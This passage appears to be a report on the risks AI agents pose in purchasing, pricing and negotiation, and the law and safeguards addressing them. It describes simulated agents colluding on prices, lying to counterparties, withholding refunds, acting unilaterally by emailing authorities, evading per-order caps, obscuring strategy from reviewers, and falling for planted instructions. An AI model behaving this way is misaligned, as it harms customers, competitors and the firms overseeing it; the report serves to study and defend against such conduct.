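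The remedy is to check important claims against sources the counterparty doesn't control. An agent can look up a certificate in the issuer's register, contact a company through an address the firm already has, or ask to see a competing quote in writing. Payment through escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive, limits the loss if a check misses a false claim. Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited estimate that agents on one platform had paid each other more than $3 million without escrow or verification.

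A dishonest offer can also succeed because of its wording. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested agents in two competitive games by offering them a secret channel for coordinating with one other player. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98% of the time, even though the offer described the channel as unfair to the other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused this offer but always accepted when the same channel was described neutrally. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also refused the openly unfair version and accepted the neutral one.

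A rival could similarly invite a firm's pricing agent into a "coordination channel" and leave out the word "unfair". If the agent accepted, the firm would risk breaking competition law rather than overpaying. The acceptance rates come from games with no customers to harm, so they may not carry over to business. A firm can still avoid relying on the agent's judgement by letting it use only channels and tools the firm has approved.

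### One seller under many names

An agent can protect itself from a single dishonest seller by comparing offers. But one person can run many accounts and easily use software to give each its own name, catalogue and writing style.

Agents often compare offers less than their principals would expect. In the Microsoft market, Bansal and colleagues found that every model strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, which won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third almost never won. They estimated that answering first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, though it was only about 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resisted nearly every attempt to manipulate it, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A seller could exploit this bias without lying, by replying faster than its competitors.

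When the search tool returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few of the businesses listed. A seller that fills the list with fake firms could therefore crowd out honest ones and improve its chance of being first.

Fake sellers can also distort the apparent market price. Suppose the buyer of the $100 part asks for four quotes and receives $96, $97, $98 and $99, all from accounts that belong to one seller. The agent picks the lowest and records a successful comparison, even though an honest supplier might have charged $80.

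A second-price auction is vulnerable in a similar way. If the best honest rival bids $90 and the seller adds a fake bid of $98, a buyer who bids $100 pays $98 instead of $90. A fake bid of $105 would leave the seller with an unsold part, so the seller has to know roughly where the buyer's limit is, and a leaked limit makes the trick much safer.

The evidence that agents would fall for a coordinated group is indirect. In Anthropic's lying-source experiment, three of the four sources were honest, and one comparison strategy excluded a source once two others had contradicted it. If one liar controlled three of the four, that strategy would exclude the honest source. Invented customer reviews, an easier way to fake agreement among sources, raised payments from the two small open-weight models in the Microsoft market.

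The agent can collect proposals until a fixed deadline and compare them together, which removes the reward for speed. The firm can also count independent companies rather than accounts by checking registration numbers, bank details or ownership before a quote enters the comparison. This check adds delay and may exclude a small supplier that has just started trading.

### The cost of too much suspicion

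Liu tried several protections on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. One was a checklist that told the agent to review its duties before each step and to treat instructions in the counterparty's messages as untrusted. Another was a set of strict instructions that described the other side as an adversarial stranger and told the agent to say as little as possible. Liu also tried a software check that covered only binding steps, such as accepting an offer.

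| Protection | Reached a deal | Followed planted instructions | Revealed something confidential | Right outcome with no breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 57% | 54% | 30% |
| Checklist of duties | 55% | 20% | 49% | 30% |
| Strict instructions | 26% | 10% | 35% | 23% |
| Software check on binding steps | 54% | 35% | 57% | 33% |

The strict instructions prevented the most leaks and injections, but they also cut the number of deals by more than half, and fewer negotiations ended well overall. The software check nearly eliminated unauthorised agreements but did not protect confidential information, because it did not scan the agent's messages. Liu tested these protections on only one fairly small model, and a stronger one might follow strict instructions without abandoning so many good deals.

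An agent that trusts too little also misses true information. In another Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents discussed a choice, such as whom to hire or which property to buy, and then voted. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while the facts that showed which option was right were each known to only one agent. An agent that had all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36%.

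Distrust may not fully explain the result, since an agent can also fail to recognise that information it has is important. The result still matters for purchasing, because a supplier's unwelcome message is sometimes correct. If one of five suppliers warns that a part won't fit the buyer's machine, an agent that follows the majority or dismisses every seller's claim will order the wrong part.

Anthropic argues that simply making a model more sceptical or more trusting would fix one of these failures and worsen the other. But Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so better judgement can help with both failures.

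Training an agent to resist cheats can make the agent itself less honest. Claude Opus 4.7 was trained in business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, and Anthropic found that this had contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed that training for Opus 4.8, which then deceived less in Andon Labs' vending simulation but fell for scammers more easily and negotiated worse deals. Opus 4.8 finished with $5,787 at high effort, compared with $7,971 for Opus 4.7, and with $2,992 at maximum effort, compared with $10,937.

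GPT-6 Astra stayed honest in the same simulation and still earned more than either Opus model, so a firm does not necessarily have to choose between an agent that lies and one that suppliers can fool.

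## What the law, official guidance and model makers ask of the deploying firm

When an agent fixes prices with a rival or lies to a customer, the people harmed may have a legal claim against the firm. Most of the law behind such claims long predates language models. Courts have begun to apply it to pricing software, but the programs in those cases recommend prices that staff can override. The programs don't write emails or make deals themselves.

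### Agreement and independent reaction

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained how courts read it in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026), a case about casino hotels. A claimant must show that there was an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably. Courts usually judge reasonableness by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But if rivals agreed to fix prices or divide a market, courts presume the harm, so a firm can't defend itself by arguing that the agreed price was fair.

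Charging the same price as a rival does not prove an agreement, because two sellers can arrive at the same price independently. A claimant without direct evidence of an agreement needs additional evidence, which American lawyers call a plus factor, such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, or signs of a traditional conspiracy like exchanged assurances.

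Article 101 of the EU's main treaty makes a similar distinction, but it also covers "concerted practices", in which firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of competing. A firm may still adapt on its own to what its rivals do.

### Agents that email a price floor

In Andon Labs' July simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, and its rivals agreed. If employees of three real firms had done this, it would have been price fixing in the United States and the EU. The later cut to $2.14 would not have excused it, since the US Supreme Court has held that competitors fix prices when they agree on them, even if they later break the agreement.

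A firm whose agent did the same could argue that nobody there intended it. American courts look for a "meeting of minds" or a conscious commitment to a common scheme, and they have not settled whether two programs can have either. The counterargument is that the firm chose to give the agent control of its prices and an email account. Companies can act only through others, and they are already liable for salespeople who fix prices despite being told not to.

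European guidance leans towards holding the firm responsible. Lexgo's *Agentic AI* quotes European Commission guidelines under which a pricing practice that is illegal offline will very probably be illegal online. Prompers, Ford and Plötz, lawyers at Linklaters, conclude that a company can't avoid liability by arguing that an algorithm made the decision. They expect regulators to ask whether the company could reasonably have predicted or prevented the result. A deploying firm should therefore assume it is liable for what its agent agrees to.

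Receiving such an email can also put a firm at legal risk. In *Eturas* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice considered a message on a shared booking system that told travel agencies about a cap on discounts. The court held that judges could presume an agency had joined the arrangement if it knew of the message and did not distance itself, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it. Proof that the message was sent was not enough to show that an agency knew of it. But an agent reads whatever arrives, and a court might decide that the firm knows what its agent has read. A person at the firm should therefore see any message from a rival about prices before the agent answers it.

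### Agents that match prices without contact

An agent can generally read a rival's public prices and independently match them without breaking the law, even if both prices end up well above the competitive level. The Third Circuit noted that motive and self-interest often prove little in a market with few sellers, where avoiding price cuts can make sense for each seller acting alone. This reasoning would probably protect most of the simulated sellers that reached high prices without exchanging messages.

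Agents leave more evidence than human managers because they write down their reasoning. In the GPT-4 pricing experiment, the agents' notes contained many plans to avoid price wars. The judges in the casino case gave weight to an allegation that a software executive had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom". A private note is weaker evidence than advice to a whole industry, since a seller can decide alone that a price war would be a mistake. But the same note would look worse beside a public announcement that seemed aimed at rivals. Prompers and colleagues list such price signalling as a separate risk of using agents.

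California has made it easier to start a lawsuit over matching prices. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 325* (2025), in force since January 2026, a complaint must make a conspiracy plausible but need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. To win, the claimant must still prove that there was an agreement. A firm whose agent matched prices without any agreement could still have to hand over its logs and pay lawyers for a long time before a court clears it.

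### Rivals that buy the same pricing service

Two hotels that never communicate may both send their booking data to one software company that tells each what to charge. American lawyers compare this to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and the hotels as the spokes. The arrangement is price fixing if the hotels also have an agreement with each other, which lawyers call the rim.

In *Cornish-Adebiyi*, hotel guests allege that Atlantic City casino hotels continuously sent their unpublished prices and occupancy figures to Rainmaker, a pricing program owned by the software company Cendyn. The hotels allegedly accepted 90% of its recommendations. Overriding a recommendation required special permission, and Cendyn scored the hotels on how often they overrode one. In 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. This is surprising because casino hotels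 have a good reason to fill their rooms cheaply with people who will gamble.

A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit revived it in July 2026, holding that the allegations, if true, supported an inference that the hotels had agreed to fix prices. The guests still have to prove those allegations. The judges borrowed a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission. Under that test, if "a guy named Bob" may not collect confidential pricing plans from every competitor and tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably may not either.

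In 2025 a different appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled for Cendyn and a group of Las Vegas hotels in *Gibson v. Cendyn*. The Supreme Court declined to review that ruling in April 2026. The two appeals court rulings conflict less than Crowell's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision* suggests by calling them a split. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) explains that the Las Vegas guests had chosen not to argue that the hotels conspired with each other. The Ninth Circuit therefore only had to decide whether the software licences restrained trade. The licences did not require any hotel to charge a particular rate, and the guests had not alleged that the software passed confidential information between hotels.

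RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, reached a settlement with the US Justice Department in November 2025. A federal judge approved it the following May, as Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, reported. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) sets out the terms, several of which a buyer of any pricing agent could use as a checklist:

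- With narrow exceptions, the software can't use competing landlords' nonpublic data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease that is still running.
- Landlords must be free to reject a recommendation. If they want the software to accept recommendations automatically, each must set its own conditions.
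- Any limit on price cuts must apply equally to price increases.

These terms bind only RealPage, and the department says they reflect the facts of the rental market. The department also says, as a broader principle, that firms should not set prices using insight from competitors' confidential data.

The Justice Department has also pursued users of the software. In July 2026 it proposed a judgment against Willow Bridge, one of the largest American apartment managers. It argued that landlords had agreed to align their prices by using a product whose likely effect they understood. Crowell reports that the proposed judgment would bar Willow Bridge from using third parties' nonpublic data, even in pricing software it builds itself. The judgment would also require the company to adopt a written antitrust policy and appoint a chief antitrust compliance officer. Renters have brought their own claims,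 and Law360's *Judge Gives Final OK To $360M In RealPage Class Deals* reports class settlements worth about $360 million.

Two shops that each give the same language model their own data and public prices face much less legal risk than the casino hotels. The Third Circuit agreed that courts should not criminalise an industry's use of the same software. The risk rises if the vendor uses one client's costs, quotes or stock levels to advise a competitor, such as through shared memory or by training on client data. Section 1 also covers buyers, so the same risk arises if a negotiation service works for two rival retailers and uses the price one of them pays to bargain for the other. Before signing, a firm can ask the vendor whether it uses client data in these ways and put the answer in the contract.

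Several states have added rules on pricing software:

| Rule | Applies to | What it prohibits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | Any product or service | Using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price it recommends | In force |
| New York, section 340-b(2) | Rented homes | Helping landlords agree not to compete, knowingly or with reckless disregard | In force |
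| New York, section 340-b(3) | Rented homes | Setting rents, knowingly or with reckless disregard, on the advice of software that pools landlords' data | A court has stopped the attorney general from enforcing it for now |
| New Jersey, FAIR Act | Rented homes | Paying for, or providing, certain services that coordinate rents | Takes effect on July 1, 2027 |

The California law matters most outside housing. It makes using a shared pricing algorithm illegal only as part of an unlawful agreement or if someone coerces another firm to follow it. This is narrower than the summary by Alston & Bird (2025), which describes a ban on shared pricing algorithms that contain competitor data, even public data. But the law defines a shared algorithm broadly, as any technology that two or more firms use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price, a service level or the quantity on sale. A language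 model that two shops use to read each other's public prices might fit that definition, but the shops would break the law only if they also made an unlawful agreement or coerced another firm.

New York's rule for landlords covers software that collects rent data from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends terms (New York State Senate, *Agreements to not compete with respect to residential rental dwelling units*, 2025). On September 29, 2026, a federal judge found that the rule probably restricted protected speech more than necessary because it made no distinction between public and confidential data. The judge treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech and called the decision a "close call", according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026).

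The attorney general asked the judge to reconsider in October. Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026) warns that the order does not stop private claimants from suing. It adds that New Jersey's law may be harder to challenge on the same grounds because it is tied to nonpublic information.

### Too little law, or too much?

The agents in the GPT-4 experiment charged high prices without exchanging messages or confidential data, so Section 1 and the terms of RealPage's settlement would probably not have covered them. This is good evidence for critics who think the law covers too little. One critic, quoted by Common Dreams, called the settlement a sham because "fixing prices based on public data sets is still price fixing". That is true if the firms have agreed to do it, but the experiment suggests that customers can pay too much even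 without an agreement.

Extending the law to these cases is difficult because reacting to rivals is also how competition lowers prices, as when a shop cuts its price to match a cheaper neighbour. A court could hardly order a seller to ignore what others charge. It could perhaps restrict how firms build their pricing agents, since agents that couldn't see a rival's price kept prices lower in some experiments, but the Sherman Act doesn't clearly give judges that task.

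The opposite worry is that firms will face liability for buying a useful tool. Arman Oruc, a partner at the law firm Goodwin, points out that nobody in the software cases has alleged that one defendant called another, or that a firm bought the software on condition that its rivals did too. A columnist in Mint, who predicted nine years ago that algorithms would learn to collude and that the law would be unable to respond, now thinks existing doctrine can cover such agents but may be too broad.

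This worry depends largely on how far courts extend the Justice Department's argument against Willow Bridge. If using a product while understanding its likely effect amounts to an agreement, a shop that knew of the GPT-4 results and still told its agent to maximise long-run profit might seem to have made one. But that would extend the argument considerably, because the shop would have given its rivals nothing, while the landlords allegedly also supplied confidential data to a common system and knew that competitors did the same.

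New York's "reckless disregard" standard suggests a compromise. A firm could be liable if its managers had clear warnings of collusion and left the agent running, but not merely because the agent colluded unexpectedly. However, a firm might then avoid testing for collusion so that nobody could say it had been warned. A standard based on what the firm could reasonably have found out would remove that incentive, but it would also expose more firms to liability even though they meant no harm.

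European authorities have not settled the matter either. The European Commission's chief competition economist has said that agents colluding on their own initiative call for "serious reflections", according to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*. The acting head of the Commission's antitrust department told MLex that a broad review of pricing algorithms had found "red flags". Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing* reports that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) is screening for collusion that algorithms make possible. Oruc doubts that there is yet a workable way to enforce the law against autonomous agents.

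### False statements and contracts

The law on what an agent tells a customer is clearer. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says a British firm is responsible for an agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or provides the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is advice, but the consumer law it explains is binding. A shop would therefore be responsible if its agent promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then withheld the money, as Opus 4.6 did in simulation.

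A Canadian small-claims tribunal took the same view in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions and ordered the airline to pay compensation.

A wholesaler deceived by an agent could not rely on consumer law, only on general rules against misrepresentation and fraud. In England and the United States, those rules depend heavily on whether a statement is one of fact. In a simulation, Opus 5.5 claimed to be paying $1.00 for a soda that cost it $1.35. That would count as a false statement of fact, while a refusal to pay more than $1.00 usually would not.

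Fraud normally also requires that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. The law is unsettled on whether a model's knowledge counts as its principal's. The model's written reasoning could still show how it invented the number, and a manager who read that reasoning and changed nothing would have a weak defense.

A firm should also expect its agent's contracts to bind it. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court refused to let a trading platform cancel cryptocurrency trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The judges asked whether the programmer on the winning side had known, when writing the software, that the other side would trade at such prices only by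 mistake, and found no such knowledge. This test suits programs that follow fixed rules better than a language model, which decides what to offer during the negotiation.

If an agent agrees to pay $110 for the machine part that is worth $100 to the firm, the firm may therefore owe the full $110. A limit in the system prompt may not protect the firm, because the supplier can't see the limit and may reasonably think the agent has authority to sign. The firm is better protected if it tells counterparties at the start that no deal is final until a named person confirms it. It then has to keep to that practice, because routinely honouring unconfirmed deals would weaken the notice.

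### Government guidance and advice from model makers

The CMA's guidance explains the law and sets out practical steps. The first step, according to Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026), is to tell customers when they are dealing with an agent, particularly where this might surprise them. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* lists proper training and testing, continued monitoring, and quick improvements when problems appear. A firm that skips one of these steps does not automatically break the law, but if its agent misleads customers, the firm will find it harder to show that it took reasonable care.

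Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the government launched in January 2026 and updated in May, is also voluntary. It advises firms to assess risks before deployment, limit what an agent can access, make named people accountable, and require human approval at important points. For a purchasing agent, payment is an obvious point to require approval. The framework also covers technical controls and the information users need. It applies to agents of every kind, so a firm has to work out how to apply it to rivals and pricing.

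The American standards agency, NIST, began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, focused on security, identity and whether different systems can work together. Standard ways to verify an agent's identity could help a buyer detect one seller operating under many names, but would not reveal whether two correctly identified agents had agreed on a price. *AI agents*, an opinion from the French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, recommends open standards and making it easier for users to switch and compare services. These recommendations concern the companies that supply agents more than a shop that deploys one.

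Advice from model makers is often more specific than government guidance, but it does not bind a firm either, unless it is part of the provider's terms of use, which are a contract. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Opus 4.6 found the model more willing than earlier ones to manipulate or deceive others when its instructions told it to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective. "Maximise profit" is that kind of objective, and many firms would naturally give it to a pricing or sales agent. A prompt that also tells the agent to deal honestly and obey competition law at least avoids making profit its only goal, although instructions alone can fail.

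Anthropic's safety report for Claude Fable 5 warns against combining powerful tools with apparent evidence of wrongdoing. A purchasing agent can easily have both, because it has an email account and reads invoices, some of which may suggest bribery or overbilling. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, the older Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed journalists or the police about apparent serious wrongdoing, especially when its instructions encouraged initiative. If a purchasing agent mistook an ordinary rebate for a bribe, such an email could damage an innocent supplier and expose the firm to a legal claim.

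## Limits on what agents can do, and the evidence that they work

A system prompt that forbids collusion works only if the model follows it, while a spending cap in the payment software works whatever the model does. Safeguards that depend less on the model's compliance have mostly done better in trials, all of them simulated, but they cost more.

### The wording of the goal

Changing the sentence that sets an agent's goal takes almost no effort and can change prices substantially. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4 charged less when its instructions mentioned that undercutting increases sales. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated their comparison with DeepSeek-V3.1 in the same simulated market, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the joint monopoly price is 1.92. Over seven runs of each version, the average price was 1.73 when the instructions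 stressed profitability and 1.40 when they mentioned undercutting.

With the reminder, GPT-4's prices stayed too high, but DeepSeek's fell slightly below the competitive level, low enough that both sellers earned less than they would from ordinary competition. A firm therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will produce the same prices on another. The prompt with the reminder also encouraged risky or aggressive experiments, so the trials don't show which wording changed the prices.

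### Written prohibitions

A firm can also tell its agent what not to do. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Lin and colleagues' two-good market, where firms can collude by each leaving one good to the other firm. The agents ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in six pairings of the same or different models.

The agents had no rules in 90 runs, while in another 90 their prompts included a notice prohibiting them from coordinating output, dividing the market or holding back supply. The notice also said that these practices harm consumers and that someone might be monitoring the agents' decisions. Severe collusion, meaning far more specialisation or concentration than competition would produce, occurred in 50% of runs without rules and 44.4% of runs with the notice. A difference that small could easily be chance. With the notice,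 average collusion on a scale from 0 to 4 fell from 3.20 to 2.40 between two Grok agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 between two GPT-5 Mini agents.

The same prompt still told the agents to maximise long-run profit, and an agent that ignored the notice lost nothing. A warning about monitoring worked somewhat better in Garra's pricing market. It lowered DeepSeek's average price from 1.73 to 1.58, but six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

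Instructions may prevent accidental violations better than profitable ones. In *TradeGauntlet*, Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 trade in a simulated stock market. The only violations were accidental self-trades, in which an agent's new order matched one it had already placed. With no other controls, adding one sentence about proper conduct cut the sessions in which Sonnet did this from 10 of 30 to 2 of 30. But instructions can also reduce business while preventing few violations. Haiku had rarely made the mistake, and the added sentence mainly made it trade about a fifth less.

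### Choosing the model

Switching models can change an agent's behavior more than any instruction. In Liang and Xu's supply negotiations, only the strongest models never signed a loss-making contract. In Andon Labs' vending games, GPT-5.5 refused to join any cartel, while Fable 5 kept proposing them.

A good record on honesty is not enough for choosing a pricing agent, because a model can work honestly and still charge too much. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. All three proprietary models, which companies offer only as a paid service, kept prices above the competitive level even with three sellers.

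The firm also controls only its own agents. Agrawal and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers were more willing to compromise with buyers than GPT-4.1 sellers. The average trade price was $88.63 when all sellers used Claude, $91.44 when all used GPT and $89.37 with a mix of the two, although the margins of error overlap. A seller that switched to Claude could not control which models its rivals used.

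Model choice is therefore most useful against poor bargains, where a better model helps the party it represents whatever the other side does. The drawback is cost. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is honest but expensive.

### Closing channels to rivals

A shop rarely needs its pricing agent to write to a competitor, so blocking such messages rarely disrupts its business and removes the easiest route to explicit collusion. Blocking them is harder for a firm whose supplier is also a rival, since the two have orders to discuss. That firm could leave the channel open and monitor it.

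Agrawal and colleagues added an overseer to their simulated metals exchange, a separate model that read the sellers' messages each round and scored them from 1 to 4 for collusion. The sellers' prompt warned that colluding could cost them their trading licences, and a score of 4 limited all sellers to five-character messages. With these measures, the average trade price fell from $90.52 to $86.24. But when the sellers also received a threat over profit from a fictional chief executive, the price was $96.16 with the overseer and $96.26 without it. A firm that monitors its agent's messages while threatening it over profit may get nothing from the monitoring.

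Agents can still collude tacitly after their communication channel is closed, because they can signal to each other through prices. One of the two bottle shops can suggest $55 by charging it for a few weeks, and its rival can agree by matching it.

Prices can stay high even when no seller would punish a cut. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied simulated markets partway through a run and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one period. They then compared its rival's next price with the rival's price in the original market. Of nine prompted agents in the pricing game, only one, based on GPT-5.2, responded with a larger price cut than a seller interested only in current profit would have made. Some of the others seemed to follow rules of thumb about numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which changes only the units, these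 agents' prices moved relative to the competitive level.

These two causes need different remedies. If agents punish price cuts, slowing their reactions makes undercutting more attractive, because a seller that cuts its price keeps the extra customers for longer. If an agent misreads its market, better information or a different model could help. The firm may also gain from this fix, since pricing above the joint monopoly level reduces its own profit.

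A firm can also restrict what its agent sees and how often it sets a price. This lowered prices in the markets that Bichler and colleagues simulated, though hiding rivals' prices from only one seller was not enough. The restriction may cost little, because an agent that decides every 25 periods needs far fewer paid calls to the model. An agent restricted in this way also earned more than several standard learning programs by undercutting them, but it lost most of that advantage against programs that could work out what every possible price would have earned.

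Text from outsiders is harder to handle. *Market Signal Injection* (2026) examines attacks in which a firm influences a rival's pricing agent through misleading market commentary. It notes that removing all market commentary blocks the attack but can also discard true and useful news.

### Keeping private limits away from the model

Keeping the machine-part buyer's $100 limit in a separate program prevents the agent from revealing it, but the program needs to check more than the limit before approving a price. Suppose a seller opens at $120 and comes down $2 at a time. A program that checks only the limit will approve the deal at $100, giving the seller the entire surplus even though the agent never revealed the limit.

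The program could instead start with a price limit of $80, raise it by $1 a round, and stop at $90 unless a manager intervenes. The same seller would then have to come down to $90, leaving the buyer a gain of $10. But the talks take longer, and the firm loses some deals with suppliers that need more than $90.

No trial has compared agents that hold their limits with agents that don't. The case rests on Liu's finding that agents lost about 30% of the best achievable gain by stating their limit early. Offers can also reveal other private facts. In Liang and Xu's experiment, for example, buyers asked for quantities that nearly revealed their demand forecasts.

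An agent bidding in an auction must know what the item is worth, so the protection has to apply when it sends its bid. Albayaydh and Zhao designed rules under which software blocks a bid from reaching other bidders before the auction closes. Each bidder also commits to its bid in coded form and reveals it afterwards, so it can't change its bid after seeing the others.

### Hard limits on price and spending

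A hard limit is a rule that software outside the model enforces, such as a spending cap. For purchasing, the most useful limit may be a profit check. In an earlier example, a buyer paid $4,700 for 80 units that would bring in about $4,560 on average. A few lines of code could reject that contract however confident the agent was. Liang and Xu consider such an automated check necessary for weaker models, but they did not test one. Its accuracy would depend on the firm's estimate of what the goods will earn, which is much harder to make for a consulting contract than for a $30 product.

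Nandi and colleagues tested hard limits on the trading agents that sometimes bought from themselves. Their software rejected any order that would match one of the agent's own, was too large, or was spread over too many prices. With these limits, Sonnet made no trades with itself, but it also completed about 15% less legitimate trading. Only 16 of the 89 rejected orders would have been self-trades, while 63 broke the rule about too many prices. That rule seems to have caused most of the lost trading without preventing self-trades, so the firm could probably have loosened it and still stopped them.

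An agent can also get around a limit on each order by splitting a large order into smaller ones. A rule that blocks an order for 60 units may let through six orders for 10. Nandi and colleagues wrote a program that placed six such orders and cancelled whatever remained of them after they had moved the price. It made money in all 40 simulated sessions when the software checked orders one at a time and lost money in all 40 when a cap covered the total. These results depend on how the researchers made the market react to large orders, but a purchasing agent can split orders too. With a $500 cap per order, it can spend $4,500 in ten orders of $450. A firm therefore also needs caps on totals per day and per supplier.

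When an agent operates under a hard limit, its rejected attempts are more informative than the absence of violations, which is little evidence of how the agent behaves. If the software stops the agent at twice the normal quantity and an alarm goes off only at three times, the alarm will never go off, however badly the agent behaves.

Price caps have a different weakness. A cap that all rivals know about gives them an obvious high price to settle on without communicating. If a marketplace caps the two bottle shops' prices at $50 and both charge $50, each sells 50 bottles and makes a profit of $2,000 a week. That includes $200 of the $225 in extra profit each could have made as part of a joint monopoly, so the cap removes only 11% of the gain from colluding.

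A tighter cap would help until costs changed. With a cap of $42, the shops could charge little more than the competitive price of $40. But if the cost of a bottle then rose from $10 to $20, the competitive price would rise to about $46.67, and the cap would hold the shops below it. A cap linked to costs avoids this. If a firm sets its own cap and keeps it private, rivals can't use it to coordinate, but the firm's agent may still gradually raise its prices to the cap.

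Price floors protect the seller. A floor at cost would have stopped Anthropic's office shop from selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it limits the damage if a rival tricks an agent into cutting its price. But *Market Signal Injection* notes that one firm's floor does not limit losses in the rest of the market. Each firm also has to choose its floor independently, since rivals that agreed on one would be fixing prices.

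### Reviewing each action before it takes effect

A reviewer can consider circumstances that a fixed limit ignores. In-loop review means that a person, a program or another model checks each proposed action and can ask for a revision or block it. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, compared three kinds of oversight in a repeated pricing game with two sellers. In one version a simulated regulator only logged what the agents did. In another it could ask for a single revision, and in the third it could veto a price outright. They tried each version on three models:

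| Model | Effect on prices | How the agent's notes treated the regulator's cap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Veto brought them to the competitive level | As something it had discovered about the market itself |
| DeepSeek-Chat V3 | One revision took them below the competitive level | As a target to overshoot |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Above the competitive level with all three kinds of oversight | As a wall to stay just under |

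The ranking of oversight methods by effectiveness reversed from one model to another. On an index of above-competitive pricing, the estimated effect was −0.89 for a veto and −0.46 for a request for revision. A firm relying on those estimates alone would choose the veto, but DeepSeek responded best to a request for revision. A firm that replaced its model and kept the same reviewer could lose the protection without noticing. GPT-5.4 mini's behaviour is also direct evidence that an agent can treat a price cap as the price to charge.

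Anto and Vazquez also examined whether a reviewer could tell what the agents were doing from what they wrote. Each agent kept private notes, gave a public justification for its price, and filled in a form field asking it to disclose its strategy. Sometimes the public justification left out strategic reasoning in the notes, and sometimes the notes didn't make the strategy clear either. The form field was the most informative of the three, but none was reliable.

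An agent that reports its reasoning accurately can still set prices above the competitive level. Lee and Park compared the factors each agent said influenced its prices with those that statistically predicted them. With three sellers, GPT-5's explanations matched its behaviour most closely, but its prices were above the competitive level. An agent can truthfully explain that it watches its rivals and sees no reason to charge less. The most collusive model said that it meant to cooperate but gave an inaccurate account of what drove its prices.

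A reviewer should therefore judge the proposed price itself, which requires a benchmark. A real retailer can't calculate the competitive price the way researchers can in a simulation. It could use its costs plus a normal margin, or the price it charged before the agent took over, but either could be wrong after the market changes. Rejecting too many prices would also lose the retailer sales.

### Checking the messages in a negotiation

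Software can check mechanically that every message in a negotiation follows agreed rules. Albayaydh and Zhao built a checker that sits between two agents and returns rule-breaking messages to the sender. For instance, it rejects offers made out of turn or after the deadline. It also flags an offer that is worse for the sender than the sender's previous offer, but lets it through because the agent may have intended it.

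They tested the checker on two agents that had to divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other valued the second twice as much as the first. Their combined value was highest when each took all of the good it preferred, and an equal split of both goods produced only 75% of that maximum. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, negotiated in free conversation, with a fixed message format, and with the format plus the checker, 30 times each.

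All the negotiations with a fixed format ended in agreement, compared with 93% to 97% of those in free conversation, after Albayaydh and Zhao corrected for agreements their software had missed. With the format alone, agents achieved 75.8% of the best joint value using the smaller model and 83.5% using the larger one. Adding the checker changed these figures to 78.2% and 82.8%. The checker also made results more consistent, particularly for the smaller model, whose standard deviation fell from 15 percentage points to 8.

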